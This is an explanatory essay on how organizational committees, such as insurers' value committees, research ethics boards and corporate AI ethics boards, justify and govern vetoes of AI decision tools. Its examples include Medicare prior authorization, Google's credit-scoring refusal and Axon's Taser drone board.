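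Congress hasn't settled the future of the WISeR pilot. GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Signs that a condition will not hold

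A condition is weak when the operator earns more by breaking it than by keeping it. The invented plan can check this by recalculating its business case with the condition fully in force. Approve-only use, with 100 cleared files mixed back in, saves about 200 hours of review a month, worth $12,000 at $60 an hour. If the vendor charges $28,000 a month, the plan loses $16,000, which it could recover by denying one more nursing-facility stay. Unless the vendor lowers its fee or the plan openly accepts the loss, someone will be under pressure to make that denial.

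Too little time set aside for review is another early warning. Reviewing 120 denials a month at 20 minutes each takes 40 hours from people qualified to make those decisions. A budget of ten hours leaves five minutes each, and a promise of careful human review would be false from the day the committee accepted it. The lawsuit over Cigna's batch denials alleges that reviewers spent far less time than that on each claim.

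Outsiders must also be able to see when a condition is breached. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in June, Democrats in Congress were still asking CMS for its WISeR audit results, for waiting times, and for the number of denials reversed after a doctor spoke to the company's clinician. A value committee shouldn't have to write letters or sue to get such figures. If a vendor calls its logs a trade secret, the committee should treat any condition that depends on them as if it did not exist.

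Some conditions lose their force once the plan can no longer go back to working without the software. If it dismisses the reviewers whose hours the software saved, it will find reasons to keep the software even if a pilot goes badly. A launch date that nobody is willing to move is a similar sign. CMS went ahead on January 1 although doctors and one of its own companies had warned that they needed more time. A committee can ask beforehand what its managers would do if they received the same warning.

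Limits on scope can also loosen over time. EFF found that the June 2025 planning document for WISeR already listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, although the case for the pilot's safety depends partly on excluding care that can't wait. An approval for nursing-facility requests should therefore lapse if the plan uses the tool for anything else, so that managers have to ask again.

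One such sign is a reason to fix the condition. If the operator rejects the fix, the committee should refuse, because it now knows it would be approving the system without the condition. At the invented plan, the committee should refuse the tool as submitted, since its denial recommendations would fall on patients who rarely appeal and the plan would profit from the mistakes. The committee can offer to approve, for six months, a version that only clears requests, with the audit and the mixed-in files, at a fee the saved hours can cover. If the managers answer that the purchase makes no sense without the denials, the committee should withdraw the offer.

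## Writing the reasons for a veto

Managers whose tool passed every test but lost the vote will probably call the decision arbitrary, because the committee refused it for a reason that wasn't among the plan's requirements. They may ask what the committee couldn't refuse on that basis.

The committee can't justify its veto with a score, because the tool scored well. Similarly, research ethics boards reject scientifically sound studies, and federal agencies repeal lawful regulations, based on judgment rather than a formula. When those decisions aren't dismissed as arbitrary, it is because the people who made them gave reasons that others could read, answer and hold them to in later decisions.

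### Reasons for people who disagree

Health insurers faced much the same complaint in the 1990s, when managed care plans declined to cover some new drugs and procedures and members asked what entitled a company to decide. *Limits to Health Care* (1997), by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, treated this as a "legitimacy problem for insurers" and proposed four conditions for a fair decision, which they together named accountability for reasonableness.

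The conditions were meant for questions that no formula had settled. In 1990 Oregon's Health Services Commission ranked treatments by a cost-benefit calculation, and capping a tooth came out above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price of capping a tooth, so the same money spent on teeth bought more total benefit. Daniels discusses this ranking and a harder case in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*. Alice and Betty will both die within a week without a transplant. With one, Alice would live two years and Betty twenty. Giving Betty the one available organ adds the most years of life, but Alice can ask why she should lose her only chance. Students and health professionals disagreed widely when asked about cases of this kind, and each side could defend its answer.

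A majority vote isn't enough to settle such a disagreement. If most of a group wants chocolate ice cream, those who wanted vanilla have no reason to complain. Someone outvoted on a moral question has more reason to, and Daniels thinks she is owed an assurance that the majority acted on reasons she would count as relevant, even if she would have weighed them differently. Insurers especially owed their members this assurance, because many had no real choice of another plan.

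The publicity condition requires an insurer to make its decisions and the reasons for them publicly accessible. Daniels compares the resulting record to case law. People can use it to check whether the insurer handles similar treatments consistently over the years. The plan's members, and not only the managers and the vendor, should be able to read the reasons for a veto, since members lose any benefit the tool would have given them.

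Under the relevance condition, a reason counts only if managers, clinicians and patients can all accept it as relevant to meeting members' different needs with limited money. A manager who thinks 13 uncorrected wrong denials a month are tolerable can still accept that they are relevant. The condition also protects managers, because cost is a relevant reason and the committee can't ignore it.

The appeals condition requires that people can challenge a decision and that the decision-maker can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments. The enforcement condition requires a regulator or the organization itself to make sure the other three conditions are met, so a committee fails it by publishing its reasons only when they reflect well on the committee.

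### What a fair procedure leaves open

Suppose the invented plan's committee meets all four conditions and approves the nursing-facility tool because faster answers get patients out of hospital sooner and the savings pay for other care. Another plan's committee also meets all four conditions but rejects it because the patients the tool wrongly turned down would seldom appeal. Both committees published relevant reasons and heard objections, so the procedure doesn't show which one was right.

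Badano (2017) makes a version of this objection in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*. Almost any consideration bears on value for money in health care, so the relevance condition lets in long lists of criteria without ranking them. Members then have to weigh the criteria by intuition, and since nobody can fully explain an intuition, habit and vested interests can influence the result unnoticed. A committee inside an insurance company should worry about this more than most, because the company that pays its members has a vested interest in the result.

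In *Justice and procedure*, Rid asks how following the conditions is supposed to make a decision fair, and argues that they need to be more specific. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks a fair procedure matters only when it leads to a fair distribution, or when principles of fairness leave the details open. *Response to critics of Open and inclusive*, a reply defending a World Bank report on financing health coverage, agrees that the distribution is very important but argues that procedure matters more than Hausman allows.

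Daniels and Sabin (2008) partly answer this in *Accountability for reasonableness* by saying that general requirements of justice, such as not discriminating, also constrain the decision. A committee can't make a discriminatory rule fair by publishing it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* adds a distinction between a right decision and a legitimate one. Someone can believe that a defendant was guilty and still accept a verdict of not guilty after a fair trial. In the same way, a manager can accept that the decision was the committee's to make while still thinking it was a mistake and arguing against it.

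Neither answer settles how much weight the committee should give each reason, so Badano's objection still partly holds. The committee can at least write its weights down. In the earlier example, choosing the higher cut-off for a denial tool meant paying about $10,700 for each wrong denial avoided. The members still rely on intuition, but if they accept that price in March and reject one of $2,000 in June, a reader can compare the two decisions and ask why they differ.

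Daniels would exclude reasons that rest on religious faith, because people who don't share the faith can't accept them as relevant. A committee could instead hear reasons of every kind and judge each by how consistent and plausible it is. It probably doesn't have to choose between these policies. One member may think God commands care for the sick, another that insurance is a promise, and a third that the harms outweigh the benefits. They can all vote for the same veto if they agree on a reason that people outside the committee can examine, even if they disagree about why it matters.

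### How research ethics boards refuse

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in US law, have issued written refusals for decades. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board that disapproves a study must tell the researcher why in writing and let her respond in person or in writing. The boards have a list of criteria, but some require judgment, such as the criterion that risks to participants be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

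The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) section also requires a board's minutes to show who attended, what the board did, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, the basis for requiring changes to research or refusing it, and a summary of any disputed issue and how the board resolved it. The US health department and the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on these minutes in 2017, after both had cited boards for keeping poor ones. The guidance's examples of failures include minutes that describe a vote only as "passed unanimously". Boards needn't record votes by name or write a transcript, but they should record why a member with a conflict of interest did not take part.

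The right to respond does little for a researcher if using it takes months. WCG IRB, a commercial board, promises in the *Reconsiderations* part of its handbook to schedule a request for reconsideration as promptly as a new proposal and to charge nothing for it. The invented plan could copy both terms for managers who want to contest a veto.

These duties haven't made the boards consistent. Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues submitted a single low-risk study for review at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, although it didn't qualify. Thirty-one gave it a quick review, ten sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months. In *Inconsistency and Institutional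 Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported an earlier test in which 22 boards at major universities judged the same flawed proposals. The boards applied ethical and scientific standards differently from one another, and individual boards applied them differently from one proposal to the next.

Some of the variation may be harmless, since boards answer for different hospitals and patients. But it is hard to think of a local reason for the same study to be exempt in one place and forbidden in another. The federal government responded by requiring a single board, starting in 2020, for most federally funded studies that run at several US sites. This removes the visible disagreement, but one board's mistake now applies at every site. Using one piece of software to make decisions everywhere has the same problem.

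A value committee can measure its own consistency before anyone accuses it of being inconsistent. It could split into two panels and have both judge the same ten old proposals. If each panel decided by coin toss, the two would agree on five proposals on average, and on nine or more only about once in a hundred tries. Agreement on six would be little better than chance, and it would be better for the committee to discover that in an exercise than in a dispute with a vendor.

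### The airbag case

The best-known statement of the test federal courts use for arbitrary decisions by government agencies comes from a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case about car safety. A federal rule required manufacturers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and most planned to use belts that people could detach. In 1981 the traffic safety agency cancelled the whole requirement, reasoning that many people would detach the belts. Insurers, including State Farm, sued, and the Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary.

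The Court asked whether the agency had examined the relevant data and connected the facts to its decision, not whether the Court would have made the same choice. An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be a mere difference of opinion. If people would detach the belts, the traffic agency had a reason to stop accepting detachable belts. But it ignored an important part of the problem by never discussing whether to require airbags, which it still thought worked.

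Neither this test nor the rules for ethics boards apply to a private insurer's committee, but several points from the case carry over. One is that a decision should be judged by the reasons its makers gave when they made it. In court, the car makers' lawyers offered decent arguments against airbags, but the justices wouldn't consider them because they were not the agency's reasons. If the invented plan's chair thinks of a better argument a month after the veto, the committee should vote again on that argument instead of quietly adding it to the file.

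The Court also limited how many alternatives an agency has to discuss. The agency needn't cover every device imaginable, but it can't skip an obvious one that the existing rule already allows. For a tool that recommends both approvals and denials, a version that recommends only approvals is about as obvious an alternative as airbags were in that case.

The agency had also relied on "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would use the belts. The Court accepted that officials must often decide without conclusive data, but it wanted them to explain the evidence they had and, generally, why they were acting before looking for more. A committee that refuses a tool because its effects are uncertain therefore has to say why it didn't order a trial first.

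Courts still apply the test. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists recent Supreme Court decisions that rely on it but warns that the Court could cut it back, because the underlying statute requires much less explanation. In 1935 the Court upheld a regulation because a lawyer could suggest a plausible reason for it, whether or not the regulators had thought of that reason. A committee that refused without giving reasons would be asking to be judged by the 1935 standard.

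Giving reasons for a decision also doesn't stop reviewers from judging it politically. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) found that federal appeals judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions as arbitrary than liberal ones, and that judges appointed by Republicans did the opposite. A plan's executives could read a veto with a similar bias, finding the reasoning weak whenever the tool would have saved money. Clear reasons don't prevent this, but they make it easier for a third party to see who is being unreasonable.

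### What to put in the record

A committee should write its record so that outsiders can understand its reasons. A court has already ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its AI review board's papers on nH Predict, so a lawyer may advise the hypothetical plan's committee to write as little as possible. But brief minutes don't protect a careful committee. Nobody can tell from the quoted minutes whether UnitedHealthcare's committee members were right to accept the company's explanation for the extra denials in testing.

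Engineers have a useful format for this called an assurance case, which breaks a claim such as "this system is safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied it to ethical questions about Dora, a voice program that phones British patients after cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Their top claim is that nobody affected could reasonably object to the system's use. Beneath it, they set out who benefits, who bears the risks and who loses some freedom. They say the format isn't a checklist. The exercise revealed a risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians that they hadn't expected.

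A veto reverses that top claim. Under this standard, a committee can approve a system only if it is satisfied about every affected group, but it can refuse one because a single group has an objection that the operator can't or won't meet. A veto record can therefore be short. It needs eight parts: the facts the committee accepts, the ground for the veto, the evidence, the alternatives it weighed, the best case for approval, any dissent, what would change the decision, and a review date.

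The committee should list the passing assessment among the facts it accepts. If it leaves out the good test results, or hints that they are suspect, the vendor will use its reply to defend the tool's accuracy, which nobody disputed. Someone who favors approval should write the best case for it, because opponents tend to write a weak one. The committee should state what the managers could do to change its decision. It should also set a review date, since the facts may change even if the managers do nothing.

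The record below, for the invented plan's tool, assumes that the audit found that 13 of 100 uncontested denials were wrong, that the vendor charges $28,000 a month, and that the plan's managers turned down an outside check.

> On March 1 the committee refused the nursing-facility tool as submitted, by six votes to two. The head of post-acute care, whose budget would gain from the tool, did not take part. The tool passed its technical assessment, agreeing with our reviewers on 95% of past requests, and its errors fell about evenly across the groups we compared. The security team and the lawyers had no objection, and we do not claim that the tool is less accurate than our reviewers. We refused it because the plan keeps about $16,000 whenever it wrongly denies a stay and nobody appeals. We will not approve software that recommends denials under that incentive unless someone who does not share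 the savings checks for mistakes. Of 120 denials in a month, patients appealed 22 and we reversed 21. We estimate from the audit that 13 of the other 98 were wrong. The tool costs $28,000 a month, and we now spend about $20,000 a month on reviewing these requests, so it could not pay for itself even if it replaced every reviewer. Managers named no other source of savings except more denials. An outside doctor could check each denial before the patient leaves the hospital, for about $8,000 a month, but managers declined this on February 12 because an outsider would have the last word on coverage. Clearer denial letters would help only patients who are able to appeal. We would approve a version that only clears requests, for six months and with continued audits, if it cost no more than the $12,000 of staff time it would save each month. The best case for approving the tool is that our reviewers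 make about 34 wrong denials a month, and the tool might make fewer and would answer many requests the same day. If it did make fewer, our refusal will hurt patients who never learn of it. The two dissenting members would have run the tool silently for three months and approved it if outside doctors found fewer than 34 wrong denials a month, because they think the number of patients harmed matters more than who profits. We would change our decision if managers accepted the outside check and a silent run showed no more wrong denials than we make now. We will review the decision on September 1, or within 30 days of managers accepting the check.

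It is a strength of this record that managers can dispute it. They might argue that the additional denials would all be of stays that patients didn't need. That could be true, and the outside doctor they turned down would be the person to show it. They might also side with the two dissenters, who make a good argument. The majority would reply that a three-month trial measures the tool only during those months, while the plan would keep profiting from undetected mistakes for as long as it used the tool.

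The committee could have sent the managers a much worse letter about the same decision. Each sentence of that letter, on the left, has an avoidable fault.

| The bad version | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "After careful consideration, the committee has ethical concerns about this tool." | It names no ground, so there is nothing to answer |
| "Tools of this kind have a 90% error rate." | The figure comes from appealed denials at another company, and the committee has just accepted a 95% agreement score |
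| "There is substantial uncertainty about the effect on members." | It doesn't explain what is uncertain or why the committee didn't ask for a trial |
| "Approval could also attract negative media coverage." | The committee would have to approve the same tool if it could keep it secret |
| "No alternative would address these concerns." | An approve-only version is the obvious alternative, and nobody discussed it |
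| "The decision was unanimous." | It gives no count, and two members voted the other way |
| "The vendor may resubmit once it has resolved the issues." | The vendor can't tell what would count as resolving them, or by when |

Most of these sentences would seem ordinary in a company email. Managers who received the letter could reasonably call the veto arbitrary, although the decision was the same.

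### How one veto binds the next

When the committee gives a reason for a veto, it commits itself to applying that reason to similar cases. Suppose that in May another vendor offers the plan software that recommends when to stop paying for a stay. The plan would again keep the money from mistakes that patients didn't contest, so the committee has to offer the same terms as in March or explain what is different. Software that recommends refusing a facility's bill after the patient has gone home may well be different. If the facility can't bill the patient instead, it bears the loss from the mistakes, and it has staff whose job is to dispute them.

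A veto can also call earlier approvals into question. If the committee last year approved a tool that recommends denying MRI scans, the reason given in March seems to apply to that tool too, and the committee should reopen the approval before a manager points out the inconsistency. The hardest comparison is with the plan's own reviewers, who deny stays on the same terms without software. The committee may have no authority over them, but it can send the audit to the utilization management committee, which does. Otherwise managers can fairly object that the committee vetoed software for doing what it tolerates from reviewers.

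Following an earlier decision that was wrong has both benefits and drawbacks. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia says that she can't bend the law even once, because people would record the exception as a precedent and errors would follow. Thomas Hobbes took the other side, writing that "No mans error becomes his own Law". *Foolish Consistency* (1996), by the legal scholar Christopher Peters, opens with both passages and argues against treating consistency with a mistake as a form of justice. If the March veto was wrong, the vendor in May gains nothing from receiving the same wrong treatment.

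Administrative law offers a workable compromise. Pierce explains that an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives adequate reasons. The Supreme Court relied on this duty as recently as 2025. Four justices in the airbag case went further, thinking that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. Pierce worries about the effects of routine reversals. The federal government used to change its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study counted as many as 20 changes in three years.

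A committee whose membership changes could reverse itself just as abruptly. Before departing from an earlier veto, it should cite the veto and state whether the facts, the law or the members' own judgment has changed. A change of judgment is legitimate, but if new members present it as a change in the facts, the next vendor will distrust both decisions.

### Google's refusal to score borrowers

Google's cloud computing division went from refusing individual projects to adopting a general rule within about a year. Reuters reported in September 2021 that a financial services company had asked the division a year earlier to build AI to judge people's creditworthiness, a market the division expected to become worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020, an internal ethics committee called Lemonaid, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against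 the deal. The committee concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and so might repeat past discrimination against people of color and other marginalized groups.

Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. A committee member and her counterpart in sales both wanted a broader ruling. The committee then suspended all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until someone resolved its concerns. This was probably a relief to the sales staff, who could stop spending weeks on deals the committee would refuse.

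The rule is easier to defend as a way of treating like cases alike than as a statement of values. Four refusals for the same reason are a good basis for a general policy. But Google's reason was that a model trained on past loans could reproduce bias, which can partly be tested, and the policy as quoted set no test. Google told staff that research into unfair bias would first have to catch up with its ambitions, but the policy didn't specify how small a gap between groups would be enough, who would decide, or when the committee would look again. The category, anything related to creditworthiness, was also wide enough to include a tool that searched a bank's rejected applications for people it should have accepted, though that tool's mistakes would fall mostly on the bank.

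Early in the pandemic, IBM's ethics board gave a better reason for refusing a client that wanted facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. It said that manual checks would work without putting anyone's photograph in an AI database. The board had weighed an alternative, and the client could have disputed the reason by showing that manual checks didn't work.

The suspension was still in force when Reuters described it. Google's usage policy for its generative models, revised in December 2024, bars customers from letting them make automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in finance and other "high-risk domains" without human supervision. Lenders can therefore use the models if a person supervises. But the policy covers what customers do with a general product, while the 2020 suspension covered what Google would build for a lender, so the policy doesn't show that the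 suspension has ended. Google circulated the suspension to its staff and told reporters about it a year later, so a borrower or a bank has no published decision to look up. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition was meant to solve this problem.

### Turning a ground into a threshold

The invented plan's committee could turn its March veto into a formal rule that no software may recommend a denial unless an outside doctor checks the denial before the patient leaves the hospital. Vendors would know this before they built anything, and managers couldn't reopen the argument with every purchase. A reason for a veto is ready to become a rule when the committee has relied on it several times, an assessor can check it without making the moral judgment again, and the rule would have given the right answer in the committee's past cases. The committee should test the rule on those cases, including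 the ones it approved, before adopting it.

Other grounds for a veto are hard to turn into routine checks. For example, someone has to read the business case and judge whether the plan could admit the tool's aim to its members. If the committee instead had managers state the aim on a form, they would all state an acceptable one, whatever the real aim was.

A numerical limit creates a different problem, because a plan can meet it without reducing wrong denials. Suppose the plan adopts a rule that no more than 10% of uncontested denials may be wrong. With 13 wrong denials among 98, the rate is 13.3%, and the plan fails. Then staff start recording 40 plainly ineligible requests as denials instead of sending them back informally, and nobody appeals them. The rate drops to 13 in 138, or 9.4%, and the plan passes, though the same 13 patients a month go without care.

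A sharp cutoff also treats people on either side of it very differently. NICE, the British agency that decides which medicines the National Health Service will pay for, compares a treatment's cost with the healthy years it adds. Badano describes a series of considerations that NICE has added to weigh against that figure. One was a premium for end-of-life treatments, which from 2009 generally required that patients had less than 24 months to live and would gain at least three more months. Patients with 26 months left could be almost as ill and get no premium. In 2022 NICE replaced the premium with two levels of extra weight for severe illness. The new rule is fairer to people near the old cutoff, but it also has cutoffs.

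If the committee turned every ground for a veto into a threshold, its review would become a longer technical assessment, and nobody would be left to refuse a system that passed but still ought to be refused. Vendors would design for the list of thresholds, and members would have little reason to ask about anything else. Vendors would also learn what the plan forbids without learning why, so they would be less likely to notice when a new product did the same harm in another way.

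The committee can keep most of the benefit of its rules by using them only to refuse tools, not to approve them. A tool that breaks a rule is refused without a meeting, unless managers ask for an exception and give reasons. A tool that satisfies every rule still comes before the committee, though vendors will object that this leaves them guessing. To reduce the guesswork, the committee can hear a proposal before the plan signs a contract, when a refusal wastes only the vendor's presentation and not a finished product. Each rule should also list the vetoes it came from and have an expiry date, so that members who want to renew it have to read the cases and decide whether they still agree.

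## Who may cast a veto and who may reverse it

In March, the invented plan's committee voted six to two against the nursing-facility tool and gave the managers its reasons in writing. The managers may still want the tool. Whether they can buy it depends on rules the plan should have settled before the vote, such as who appoints the committee's members, how many votes a refusal needs and whether a manager can overturn one.

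### Two committees that could only advise

Axon, which makes Tasers, also sells body cameras and software to police. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy. The arrangement seemed to work at first. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered the company's plan for a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

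On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would build Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Its ethics board had voted on a very different use. Members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. Nine of them resigned on June 6, complaining in the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon halted the project.

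Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that Taser-armed drones could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea. The second point is partly fair, since an announcement lets far more people object than a private board meeting does. But Smith had announced the formal start of development, not just an idea for discussion, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, and Smith kept promoting Taser drones, using a made-up story in which one prevents a shooting at a daycare center.

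The resignations stopped the project within days, which the 8–4 vote had not done. But the members could resign only once, and afterward they no longer saw Axon's plans. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. The board had advised against this product in 2019. Face recognition has improved since then, so a new review might reasonably have reached a different answer, but the nine who resigned were no longer on the board to take part in one.

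West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham in England, also has a committee that can only advise, and the chief constable makes the final decision. The force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up the committee in 2019 to review data projects. Unlike Axon's board, it routinely posts its minutes and advice online.

In 2020 the committee considered a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had estimated its accuracy at up to 75%. Wired reported that the figure for the West Midlands fell below 20% after they found a coding error in the training data. The committee unanimously refused to support that version of the tool, and work on it stopped.

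That outcome doesn't show that the force would obey a values veto, because the tool had plainly failed a technical test and few officers would have wanted it. It matters more that the West Midlands committee publishes its minutes, so anyone who reads them can see when a chief constable ignores its advice. At Axon, by contrast, the public learned of the 8–4 vote from people who were leaving. But publication may make officers hesitate to bring half-formed ideas to the committee. The committee will also need a new sponsor, because the UK government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

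### The one-way rule for research

US research ethics boards have much more power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46.112, *Review by Institution*), university or hospital officials may reject a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one it refused. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same rule to the research it regulates (eCFR, *Review by institution*).

A study can go ahead only if both the board and the institution agree. A hospital director can therefore cancel an approved study because the hospital has no beds for it, but she can't overturn a rejection, even if the study would bring in a large grant.

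Officials who can't approve a study could still put pressure on the board. To try to prevent this, Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* tells researchers that the board's decisions are final, that they should take complaints to the chair or the compliance office, and that they must not contact university executives after a refusal. The page gives federal rules as the reason, but it goes further than 46.112, which restricts what officials may approve, not whom researchers may talk to.

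The rule has two gaps that an organization copying it should know about. The institution usually appoints the board's members, so it can replace them. A sponsor can also take a refused study to a different board. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors disclose earlier reviews by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006.

### The committee that Medicare Advantage plans must have

Insurers already work under a version of the one-way rule. CMS's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023) created 42 CFR 422.137, which since January 2024 has barred a Medicare Advantage plan from using any utilization management policy, including prior authorization, unless its utilization management committee has reviewed and approved it. Managers can't use a policy the committee refused, though they can drop one it approved. The committee must review the policies again every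 year.

UnitedHealthcare's *Utilization Management Program Description* requires its committee to approve every service that the company adds to or removes from its prior authorization lists. The eCFR's *Medicare Advantage (MA) and step therapy for Part B drugs* section requires a similar committee to approve step therapy programs, in which a patient has to try a cheaper drug before the plan will pay for a more expensive one.

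But the utilization committee's main job is to keep a plan's policies consistent with what traditional Medicare covers, so it isn't a value committee. A policy can meet that standard while the plan profits from every mistake its staff make in applying it. The regulation also refers to policies and procedures, not software. UnitedHealthcare's committee voted on software two years before the rule existed, but another plan could decide that a new tool needs no vote because it only carries out a policy the committee has already approved.

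The plan's medical director leads the committee. Most members must be practicing physicians, and at least one of them must be independent of the plan and free of conflicts of interest. The committee also needs an expert in the care of older or disabled people. Correa, in *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules*, notes that plans don't have to include any enrollees. A single independent physician can challenge a decision but will lose whenever the plan's employees vote together.

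### The equity expert and the yearly analysis

In April 2024 CMS added a member with expertise in health equity to these committees. It also told them to publish a yearly analysis of how prior authorization affected plan members with low incomes or disabilities. Correa writes that CMS had data showing that plans denied care to people with both Medicare and Medicaid up to twice as often as to other members, even though those with both made fewer requests on average.

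Plans were never held to the duty to publish. In April 2025, CMS declined to adopt a more detailed version of the analysis, along with its proposed guardrails for AI (CMS 2025). On June 16, 2025, about two weeks before plans had to post their first reports, it stopped enforcing the 2024 requirements. It proposed to repeal them in November and did so on April 2, 2026, in its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026). The repeal took effect on June 1, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026).

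CMS listed the equity requirements among several "duplicative and burdensome" rules that it believed had limited choice, hindered innovation and raised costs. These reasons aren't specific to the committees, since the list also covers matters such as call-center hours. *Summary of CMSs Contract Year 2027 Proposed Rule for Medicare Programs* (2026), by the actuarial consulting firm Wakely, gives more specific reasons. CMS had come to think that the analysis was a poor way to collect baseline figures on prior authorization and had little effect for the work involved, and that the agency could get data in other ways. Insurers had complained about the burden from the start.

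Critics answered mainly that patients would lose information. Justice in Aging (2026), which represents low-income older people, argued that the reports would have been the first to let people compare individual plans on prior authorization. It added that a denial or delay by a Medicare plan can hold up care that Medicaid would have paid for. The American College of Physicians (ACP 2026) also objected to dismantling the equity requirements.

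The government is right that the analysis was weak, because it didn't separate one service from another. But CMS itself had declined to adopt the version that did. The remaining requirements don't duplicate the analysis. Since 2026 insurers have had to publish eight figures on prior authorization, but Correa explains that these cover whole contracts, which can include hundreds of plans, and don't separate members by income or disability. The claim that the analysis had limited impact is also hard to assess, since CMS stopped enforcing the requirement before the first reports were due.

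The burden argument is even weaker when applied to the expert member, because a committee of physicians that already meets can add one person with little extra work. CMS may loosen the rules further. Wakely notes that the agency asked for comments on whether to revise the committees' membership and duties more broadly. Any plan can choose to keep the expert and the analysis, and the invented plan's value committee should ask for separate figures on nursing-facility requests.

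### Who sits and who appoints them

The membership rules for research boards are a better model for a value committee than Medicare's. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection Of Human Subjects* rules require at least five members, including at least one scientist, one person with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution. No member may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest.

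How members get and keep their seats matters as much as their qualifications. Blue Shield of California's *Medical Services Committee Functions* describes a committee whose members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed by the committee, subject to approval by the company's board of directors. This is a sensible way to staff a working medical committee. On a value committee, though, a doctor who voted to block something the company wanted would need its directors' approval within a year to keep her seat. She might vote the same way, but she would know that her vote could affect her reappointment.

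The invented plan's committee has nine members, including the head of post-acute care, who sat out the March vote. The plan could limit each member to one three-year term, replace a third of them each year, and let the directors remove a member only for misconduct or absence. The directors could choose the members who work for the plan, and an outside body, such as the state medical society or a patients' organization, could choose the others. A member who can't be reappointed doesn't need to please whoever chose her, but she leaves just as she has learned how the plan works.

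It is harder to settle whether the people a system evaluates should have votes. Organizations usually consult them instead. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2023 Policy and Technical Changes* (2022) proposed that Medicare Advantage plans for people who also have Medicaid set up committees of enrollees to give their views on access to care, and CMS adopted the idea that year. These committees only advise, as did Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients. The city was free to set aside the council's written request to end the Smart Check experiment.

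US research rules go further for prisoners. When a study involves them, at least one voting member of the review board must be a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners, and most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. Prisoners can't easily refuse what the people holding them propose, so regulators gave them a seat on the board that can refuse for them. Although patients waiting in a hospital bed for an insurer's decision have more freedom than prisoners, they don't have much more choice at that moment.

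There are good objections to copying this. One or two patients can't represent a plan's whole membership. Those who are well enough to read 80 pages and attend a monthly meeting differ from the people who abandon their appeals. A patient with a particular disease may press for coverage of her own treatment. The plan could reduce these problems by drawing two committee members at random from people it denied coverage in the past two years, or their caregivers, and paying them for their time. It should appoint two because a lone patient among professionals will probably say less.

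These two would vote on the committee but have no separate veto, since the plan also has to consider enrollees who aren't asking for care.

### How many votes a refusal needs

The rule for counting votes determines what happens when members can't agree. A research board can approve a study only if a majority of the members present vote for it, so a tie is a refusal and an abstention counts against the study. Blue Shield's committee also decides by majority, but only its physicians vote and three of them make a quorum, so two doctors could decide a question for the whole company.

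Suppose nine members vote independently, and each votes to refuse a harmful tool 70% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time.

| Votes needed to refuse, out of nine | Harmful tools refused | Harmless tools refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four (so approval needs six) | 97% | 27% |
| Five | 90% | 10% |
| Six | 73% | 3% |

If the plan raises the number of votes needed for a veto from five to six, the committee will refuse about 7 fewer of every 100 harmless tools but approve about 17 more of every 100 harmful ones. If harmful and harmless tools are equally common, the six-vote rule is worth having only if a wrong refusal does more than twice as much damage as a wrong approval. Real committees make more mistakes than the table suggests, because members hear the same presentation and tend to be wrong together.

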